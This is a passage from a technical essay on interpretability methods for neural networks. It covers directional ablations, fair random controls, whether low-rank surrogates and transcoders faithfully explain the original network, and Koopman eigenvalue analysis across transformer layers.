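Reading a direction shows what information it carries. To test whether the network relies on it, an experimenter has to change it in the original network. Let the columns of $Q$ be $k$ perpendicular unit vectors at the segment's output, $y$ the activation for the current input, $\bar y$ the average activation and $y^{\circ}$ the activation for some other input. There are three common edits:

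$$y-QQ^{\top}(y-\bar y),\qquad \bar y+QQ^{\top}(y-\bar y),\qquad y+QQ^{\top}(y^{\circ}-y).$$

The first removes this input's components along the $k$ directions, the second keeps only those components, and the third replaces them with the other input's components. In the readout example, removing direction 2 changes no answer, and keeping only direction 2 makes all answers the same. Swapping the components along direction 3 between two inputs swaps their answers.

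Removal can miss a direction that the network does use. Suppose that two outputs always agree and the readout answers yes if either is positive. Removing one of them changes nothing because the other still supplies the answer, so the experimenter has to remove both together. Edits can also produce activations that never occur on real inputs, and the network's response to those may say little about its normal operation. Ahmad and colleagues reduce this risk by filling in removed directions with values from a similar prompt that has a different answer, instead of with zeros. (They make an exception for the matrices that compute attention scores.)

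One study trained a weight between 0 and 1 for each singular direction instead of choosing directions by size, penalising both the KL divergence from the original model and the number of directions in use. On a task involving names, about 9% of the directions gave a KL divergence of 0.21 and an accuracy of 70%, compared with 79% for the full model. The result was less convincing on a number-comparison task, where about 5% of the directions gave a similar divergence but an exact-match score of only 0.33.

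The trained selections had a much lower KL divergence than selections of the largest directions or of random ones. This is direct evidence against ranking by singular value, but the comparison was uneven because only the trained selections were optimised for the task. Training the same weights on a randomly rotated set of directions would show whether singular directions are special or whether training would succeed with any set.

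As a control, Franco and colleagues rotated the singular vectors at random while keeping the matrix's rank and singular values the same. Attention was no longer concentrated in a few terms. The concentration must therefore come from the particular directions, because if a few large singular values were enough to produce it, it would have remained after the rotation.

### Choosing a fair random control

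The usual control for a set of $k$ directions is a random set of the same size, but matching only the rank makes this a weak control. In a space of $d$ dimensions, $k$ random directions account for an average of $k/d$ of the variance. Ten random directions out of 768 account for 1.3%, but the ten leading directions of a GPT-2 state can account for over 95%. Removing the leading ten changes the activation far more, so it would do more damage even if the readout were equally sensitive to every direction.

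Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, show that a random baseline can be easy to beat. They measured how much of a matrix's actual output lies along given directions in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. In the second feed-forward matrix of layer 18, singular directions of the whole matrix captured on average 1.6 percentage points more of the output than random ones. This is a large margin relative to the baseline, since a random direction in 2,304 dimensions captures only about 0.04%. When they split the matrix into blocks of columns and decomposed each block separately, the same number of directions captured 17.2 points more than random. Both kinds beat the random control easily, so only comparing them with each other shows that the SVD of the whole matrix had missed directions that carry much more of the output. Manvi and Tajreen add that capturing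 more of the output doesn't give a direction a human meaning.

A stricter control matches the size of the change as well as the rank. The experimenter shifts the activation by the same distance along the chosen directions and along random ones, then compares the effects on the answer. This isolates how sensitive the answer is to each set of directions. To test whether the chosen directions matter beyond the variance they hold, the experimenter can compare the effect of removing them with the effect of removing other directions that hold the same variance. The experimenter can also measure a second behaviour that should stay the same, as Lampinen and colleagues did when they flipped one feature's answers and left the other's intact.

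The strength of an equal-rank control depends on the layer's width. In the MNIST network of Sugishita and colleagues, ten random directions out of 20 account for half the variance on average. If keeping only the surrogate's ten leading output directions in the original network preserved accuracy, and keeping ten random ones did not, that would be good evidence that the network relies on those ten leading directions for classification.

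## Does a small faithful copy explain the original?

Sugishita and colleagues reason that if a surrogate performs well with only a small number $s$ of singular values, a restricted set of features is enough to explain how the network processes its inputs. Read modestly, this means that a compact formula reproduces the network's answers. But they also conclude that the matrix contains the essential parts of the intermediate layers in compact form, and that stronger claim needs four premises:

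1. The copy agrees with the original on the tested inputs.
2. Everything the copy passes to the readout goes through $s$ directions.
3. Those directions are features, so a small $s$ means few features.
4. Because the two networks agree, the original uses the same features as the copy.

The MNIST experiments give some support to the premises about agreement and the number of directions, but the support for each comes from different surrogates. The surrogate that scored 96.01% had full rank, while those in the rank sweep had much smaller dictionaries and were probably less accurate. Accuracy also does not show how often the two networks agreed.

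### What the rank counts

A plain linear map of rank $s$ depends on only $s$ weighted sums of its inputs and ignores any change that leaves those sums the same. With a dictionary, this is no longer true. Writing $A=U\Sigma V^{\top}$ as before, the shortened surrogate is

$$\hat y=\sum_{i=1}^{s}\sigma_i\,v_i\,\bigl(u_i^{\top}\Phi(x)\bigr).$$

Each $u_i^{\top}\Phi(x)$ is a single number, but it can depend on every function in the dictionary and therefore on every input. If the dictionary contains all monomials up to degree 2, the number can be any quadratic polynomial in the 20 coordinates. A segment that outputs the squared length $x_1^2+\dots+x_{20}^2$ along one direction therefore has rank one, even though it depends on all 20 inputs. Copying the 20 inputs unchanged is about the simplest thing a segment could do, but it has rank 20.

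The rank limits how many dimensions the output can vary in, but not how many inputs matter or how complicated their combination is. With the largest dictionary in the rank sweep, a single direction could combine the 20 coordinates with 100 radial basis functions, each of which depends on all 20 coordinates. Such a combination can be called a feature, but then saying that the replacement uses few features means only that it uses few numbers.

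### Nine directions are always enough for ten classes

The readout of the MNIST network is one affine map from 20 numbers to 10 scores, so nine directions are guaranteed to be enough. This bound is not in the paper, but it follows from the shape of the readout alone.

Let $r_1,\dots,r_{10}$ be the readout's weight vectors, so that digit class $k$ gets the score $r_k^{\top}y+c_k$. The network's decision depends only on the differences between scores. All of these follow from the nine differences

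$$(r_k-r_{10})^{\top}y+(c_k-c_{10}),\qquad k=1,\dots,9.$$

The nine vectors $r_k-r_{10}$ span a space of at most nine dimensions. Let $Q$ be the orthogonal projection onto that space. Projecting a vector $\hat y$ onto it does not change its dot product with any vector in the space, so

$$(r_k-r_{10})^{\top}Q\hat y=(r_k-r_{10})^{\top}\hat y.$$

Replacing $\hat y$ by $Q\hat y$ therefore leaves every score difference unchanged, so every decision and probability stays the same. For a surrogate $\hat y=A^{\top}\Phi(x)$, the projected version is $(AQ)^{\top}\Phi(x)$, where $AQ$ has rank at most nine. Every surrogate for this segment, regardless of its accuracy or dictionary, thus has a version of rank at most nine that makes the same decisions. With $K$ classes and an affine readout, the rank bound is $K-1$.

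The finding that about ten directions are enough has to be compared with this bound. If a network whose four layers did something very complicated in all 20 dimensions had an accurate surrogate, it would also have one of rank nine. The experiment does show that the fitted matrix and the readout are aligned. Truncating $A$ makes no use of the readout, yet accuracy held up at ranks just above 10, so the directions with the largest singular values must cover most of what the readout uses. One might expect this alignment after training the layers and the readout together.

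A sufficient rank well below nine would be more informative, since the network does not have to need all nine. But a small rank does not have to mean simple processing. Suppose a readout gave digit $k$ the score $2kt-k^2$, where $t$ is one number computed from the image. This score equals $t^2-(t-k)^2$, so it is highest for the digit nearest to $t$. A segment that recognized the digit and output it as $t$ would have rank one, however hard the digit was to recognize.

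Changing the number of classes could separate the effect of the readout from that of the segment. The bound is 4 for five digits and 25 for 26 letters, and a bound of 25 doesn't restrict a layer of 20 numbers. If the sufficient rank rose and fell with the number of classes, it would mainly reflect the readout. Fashion-MNIST can't provide this test because it also has ten classes. The bound is irrelevant to GPT-2, which chooses among about 50,000 tokens using activations of 768 numbers.

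### Copies that match only on familiar inputs

A copy that agrees with the original on tested inputs may not agree on new ones. In Eshbaugh's house-price data, for example, fidelity fell sharply among the lowest incomes. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this by simplifying transformers with an SVD and comparing the simplified models with the originals on inputs unlike the training data.

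Friedman and colleagues first trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of correctly nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the model must find the most recent bracket that is still open. The attention head in its second layer does this by comparing a query vector at the current position with key vectors at earlier ones, each with 32 coordinates. The researchers collected keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences, computed their SVD, and projected all keys and queries onto the leading directions, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

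Using only four of the 32 directions, the simplified model made almost identical predictions to the original on familiar bracket structures, meaning patterns of opening and closing brackets regardless of type. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably from the original's. The familiar test sequences were all short, so Friedman and colleagues also tested new structures of at most 32 symbols, and the gap remained.

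When the simplified head made an error, it tended to attend to a position an even number of steps from the right one. This is probably because the four leading directions record whether the nesting depth is odd or even, but record the exact depth less precisely than the full vectors do. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the coarse information may be enough on easier, familiar sequences.

In another simplification, Friedman and colleagues put all of an attention head's weight, which is normally spread over several positions, on the highest-scoring one. The simplified model stayed faithful on new structures. But on sequences nested more deeply than those in training, it was slightly more accurate than the original, which was right about 75% of the time. Someone who studied only the simplified model would therefore have overestimated how well the original handles deeper nesting.

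They repeated the SVD test on four-layer models trained on Java functions to predict the next character, simplifying one attention head at a time. On characters that the original model predicted correctly, the simplified model agreed with it more often in Java than in JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was larger for closing brackets and for names that had already occurred in the function, and smaller for spaces and keywords. One head appears to copy earlier words. Keeping 16 of its 64 directions reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages.

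The gap did not appear on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because other clues in human-written code also predict the brackets. In a task that translates instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, the gap was small for longer sequences and absent for combinations with a verb that the model had seen only on its own during training.

Friedman and colleagues offer two explanations for the gaps. The SVD may have missed directions that hardly vary in the training data, in which case computing it from more varied inputs would help. Or the relevant features may be present in the data but account for little of the variance, so keeping only the largest components drops them anyway. The models were small, and the experiments simplified keys and queries rather than fitting a surrogate. A segment surrogate replaces much more of the network, so it could diverge from the original at least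 as much.

### Enough, necessary, and the same mechanism

Even a copy that passes such tests may work differently from the original. Suppose a segment receives two non-negative numbers and outputs the larger one, computed as $x_1+\max\{0,x_2-x_1\}$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in every tested input. A copy that outputs $x_1$ has rank one and matches the original exactly on these inputs.

For those inputs, $x_1$ is sufficient, because one can predict every answer from it. It is not necessary to the original. If an experimenter sets $x_1$ to zero, the original outputs $x_2$, so its answer stays the same, while the copy outputs zero. The mechanisms also differ. On the input $(0.2,\,0.9)$, the original outputs 0.9 and the copy outputs 0.2. If the answers stay the same after the replacement, that shows only sufficiency, and only for inputs like those tested. To show necessity, an experimenter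 has to intervene on the original.

Testing more inputs would reveal the difference in this example, but not in every case. *How far can observation take us* calls a simplified explanation observationally faithful if it gives the same output as the full model for every input in a given domain. Two mechanisms can meet this definition and still work differently, just as two sorting algorithms can return the same sorted list by different steps.

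*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a small hand-built network to show that a replacement can match the original's outputs while computing them differently. The network computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$, for four inputs that are each 1 or −1. Its first layer checks the two pairs, and its second layer combines the results. The replacement, trained on all 16 possible inputs, reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly. But it computed the final answer directly from the four inputs, like a lookup table, and never used the two pair checks. In the original, removing the second layer's only unit destroys the answer. No test on unmodified inputs could have revealed the difference, because the replacement matched the original on all 16.

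A matrix that replaces four layers at once may be a good description of what they compute together. But it skips the intermediate steps, so it can't show the order of those steps or the intermediate results the layers use.

### Mechanistic faithfulness in replacement models

The replacement in that experiment was a kind of transcoder. A transcoder is a network trained to predict a feed-forward block's output from the block's input, with only a few of the transcoder's many units active at a time. Researchers call these units features and use them to trace how a language model reaches an answer. Transcoders are not low-rank linear maps, but the same question about copies applies to them, and there is more published work on them.

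Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, describes the concern that a replacement may match a layer's outputs through a different mechanism. In this preliminary note, the original layer computes the absolute value of each coordinate, using

$$|x_i|=\max\{0,x_i\}+\max\{0,-x_i\}.$$

A transcoder trained on varied inputs learned almost exactly these two units per coordinate. Olah then made one point, $p=(1,1,1,0,\dots,0)$, recur in the training data. The transcoder developed a unit of the form

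$$p\,\max\{0,\lambda\,p^{\top}x-b\},$$

which recognises $p$ and outputs $p$. The original layer has no special response to that point.

The difference shows up in the Jacobian. With $\lambda=1$ and $b=2$, the new unit gives the correct output at $p$. For the first three coordinates, the Jacobians of the original and of this unit at $p$ are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

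Increasing $x_1$ changes only the first output in the original, but all three in the copy. The copy uses one direction where the original uses three, so counting the copy's directions gives the wrong number for the original.

Such units appeared only when the point $p$ recurred in the data and training penalised the number of active units. Responding to $p$ with one unit instead of three reduces that penalty. A limit on rank can have a similar effect. If the original computes quantities separately but they usually vary together, the best low-rank fit may merge them.

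As a possible remedy, Olah added a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians,

$$\lVert J_{\text{original}}-J_{\text{copy}}\rVert_F^2,$$

which training can estimate cheaply by comparing how the two networks respond to random small changes. This removed the memorising unit, although some of the other units remained slightly distorted. The same comparison could test a segment surrogate. Its Jacobian should match the original's at typical inputs, and a single affine map can achieve this only if the original's Jacobian barely changes.

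Olah also gives a reason to expect limited divergence. If each transcoder replaces one layer and has to reproduce the true activation after it, the replacement model must match the original at every step. Two sorting algorithms that had to agree on the contents of memory after each operation would probably be the same algorithm. This constraint applies only partly to a cross-layer transcoder, because a unit that reads the activations at one layer can write directly to the outputs of later layers. A surrogate for several layers doesn't have to match the activations inside the segment it replaces.

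Some replacement models agree with the original only because of how researchers build them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that analysts studying one prompt usually keep the original's attention patterns and add a correction for the error at each layer. The replacement model then matches the original's activations exactly on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the features are right. When cross-layer transcoders replace the activations completely, the model's top prediction agrees with the original's on only about half of prompts.

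A replacement can match every output of the original and still lack a step that the original performs, as the hand-built example shows. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) reports that a replacement for a language model with 0.6 billion parameters chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time. The paper takes this to rule out the quality of the replacement as the reason for finding no circuit of a certain kind in that model. High agreement is not enough to rule that out, and doing so would require looking for the circuit in the original model by intervening on it.

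In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared the features in 13 public transcoders with the neurons (individual hidden units) of the feed-forward blocks that the transcoders imitate. In the later layers of the Gemma 3 models, features that closely match a single neuron account for 58% to 83% of all feature activations. The remaining features vary more between training runs and do not match the block's Jacobian.

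They conclude that only the features matching neurons correspond stably to something in the original. Their counts for transcoders of different sizes suggest a less clear division. In the smallest transcoder, with about 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in a second training run, and 7,600 of those matched a neuron. In the largest, with about a million features, 22,000 had a close match in the second run, and 10,500 of those matched a neuron. More than half of the recurring features in the largest transcoder must therefore reflect something else, perhaps combinations of neurons.

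Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a replacement from the original's own neurons, keeping only the most active ones and adding a trained linear map to their output. It reproduced the block's activations much less accurately than a transcoder did, but it changed the language model's output distribution less, as measured by KL divergence. Choosing a replacement by R² alone could therefore favour one whose mechanism is less like the original's.

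### Are Koopman spectra a property of the model?

If two analysts fit surrogates to the same network and find different directions, at most one of them has found *the* features. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, propose a quantity that different analysts should agree on: the eigenvalues of a Koopman matrix fitted across a transformer's layers. They treat depth as time, as in earlier work, but handle attention separately. If $x$ is the activation at one position, $u$ what attention adds to it, and $x'$ the activation after the layer, they fit

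$$\Psi(x')\approx A\,\Psi(x)+B\,u,$$

where $\Psi$ is the dictionary. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the eigenvalues of the fitted $A$ approach fixed true values as the number of samples $M$ grows, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt M$. No method can improve on that rate. The only remaining ambiguity is the order in which one lists the eigenvalues.

The theorem's main assumption is that the dictionary spans an invariant space. It also requires that the attention inputs vary in every direction and are uncorrelated with the dictionary values, and that extreme values are rare, though a variant relaxes this last condition. Identifying the eigenvectors as well requires well-separated eigenvalues.

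Invariance holds only approximately in practice. With Dhor and Chen's dictionary, the fit left relative errors of 15% to 30% in the three language models they tested. They acknowledge that this adds a bias which more data cannot remove. The attention inputs $u$ also depend on the state, since attention computes them from the same activations. It is reasonable either to keep or to remove the part of $u$ that the state predicts, but removing it moved the eigenvalues at least five times as much as they differed between two halves of the data.

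The theorem also concerns the model together with a dictionary. Rewriting the same functions in a different basis turns $A$ into $TAT^{-1}$, which has the same eigenvalues, but choosing different functions can change the eigenvalues. For example, the earlier rule that sends $x_1$ to $0.9\,x_1$ and $x_2$ to $0.4\,x_2+x_1^2$ has an invariant dictionary $\{x_1\}$ with the single eigenvalue 0.9. The dictionary $\{x_1,x_2,x_1^2\}$ is also invariant and has the eigenvalues 0.9, 0.4 and 0.81. All three are true Koopman eigenvalues of the rule, but the number found depends on the dictionary, so it is not a count of the system's features.

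The result does not rescue the inference from a small rank, which relies on singular values. Those generally do change when $A$ becomes $TAT^{-1}$.

Dhor and Chen's measurements support the convergence of the eigenvalues more than the interpretation of the eigenvectors. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the largest model they tested, the difference between eigenvalues fitted to separate halves of the data shrank as $M^{-0.51}$, which matches the predicted rate. In GPT-2 it shrank more slowly, as $M^{-0.29}$. When GPT-2 had to complete a sentence with the right name, removing eight eigenvectors from its activations reduced its preference for that name by 25%. Removing eight principal components reduced it by 60%, and removing random directions reduced it by no more than 7%. The eigenvectors selected for this task also differed considerably between samples.

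To check their comparisons between models, Dhor and Chen applied their method to three copies of Pythia-160M that differed only in their random starting weights. The test classified the copies as distinct in all nine comparisons, as it did for unrelated models. The copies may really differ, but Dhor and Chen attribute the result at least partly to the dictionaries, which they had fitted to each model separately. They conclude that the object that can be identified reliably is not the one a person can interpret. Reproducible eigenvalues would be useful for identifying a network, but a claim about which features the network relies on needs separate evidence.

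### When compression is good evidence

A defender of the inference can accept these objections and still argue that successful compression is informative, because most functions have no small copy. By the count given earlier, a surrogate with 120 functions and rank 10 has 1,300 free coefficients, while the recorded outputs used to fit it contain more than a million numbers. If the surrogate works on new images, it cannot have done so by memorising those outputs, so something about the segment or the digits must be simple.

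If a map of the same form, fitted directly to the correct labels, is just as accurate as the surrogate, the surrogate's accuracy may reflect how easy the digits are to separate. Images that the original network misclassifies are more revealing, because agreement on unusual mistakes can't be explained by both networks being right. Sugishita and colleagues fitted their surrogate only to images that the network had classified correctly. In the code experiments of Friedman and colleagues, agreement was lower when the original's prediction was wrong.

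There is also evidence that matching a function helps to recover its parts. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested transcoders on a model whose true features were known. The output directions they learned had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for sparse autoencoders, which only have to reconstruct an activation. But the transcoders recovered the true directions only partly, even though their prediction error was about 1%. A cosine of 0.709 means that about half of a direction's squared length lies along the true one.

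Interventions provide the most direct evidence that a replacement explains the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that an explanation drawn from a replacement model is first an explanation of the replacement. But researchers can use the replacement's features to choose an edit, then apply it to the original and observe the result. In one case, the original model answered "Sacramento" after such an edit. This check is partly independent of the replacement, because its predictions about edits would tend to fail if it misrepresented the original's computation.

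For the MNIST network, three results together might make it reasonable to conclude that the original's decisions on digits from a different collection depend on four directions at the end of the segment. First, a surrogate of rank four, well below the bound of nine, would agree with the original on those digits, including the ones the original gets wrong. Second, swapping the four corresponding components between two images in the original network would swap its answers, while swapping everything except those components would leave the answers unchanged. Third, four other directions with the same variance would not have this effect. Finding out how the four layers compute these components would still require interventions inside the segment, where the surrogate makes no predictions.
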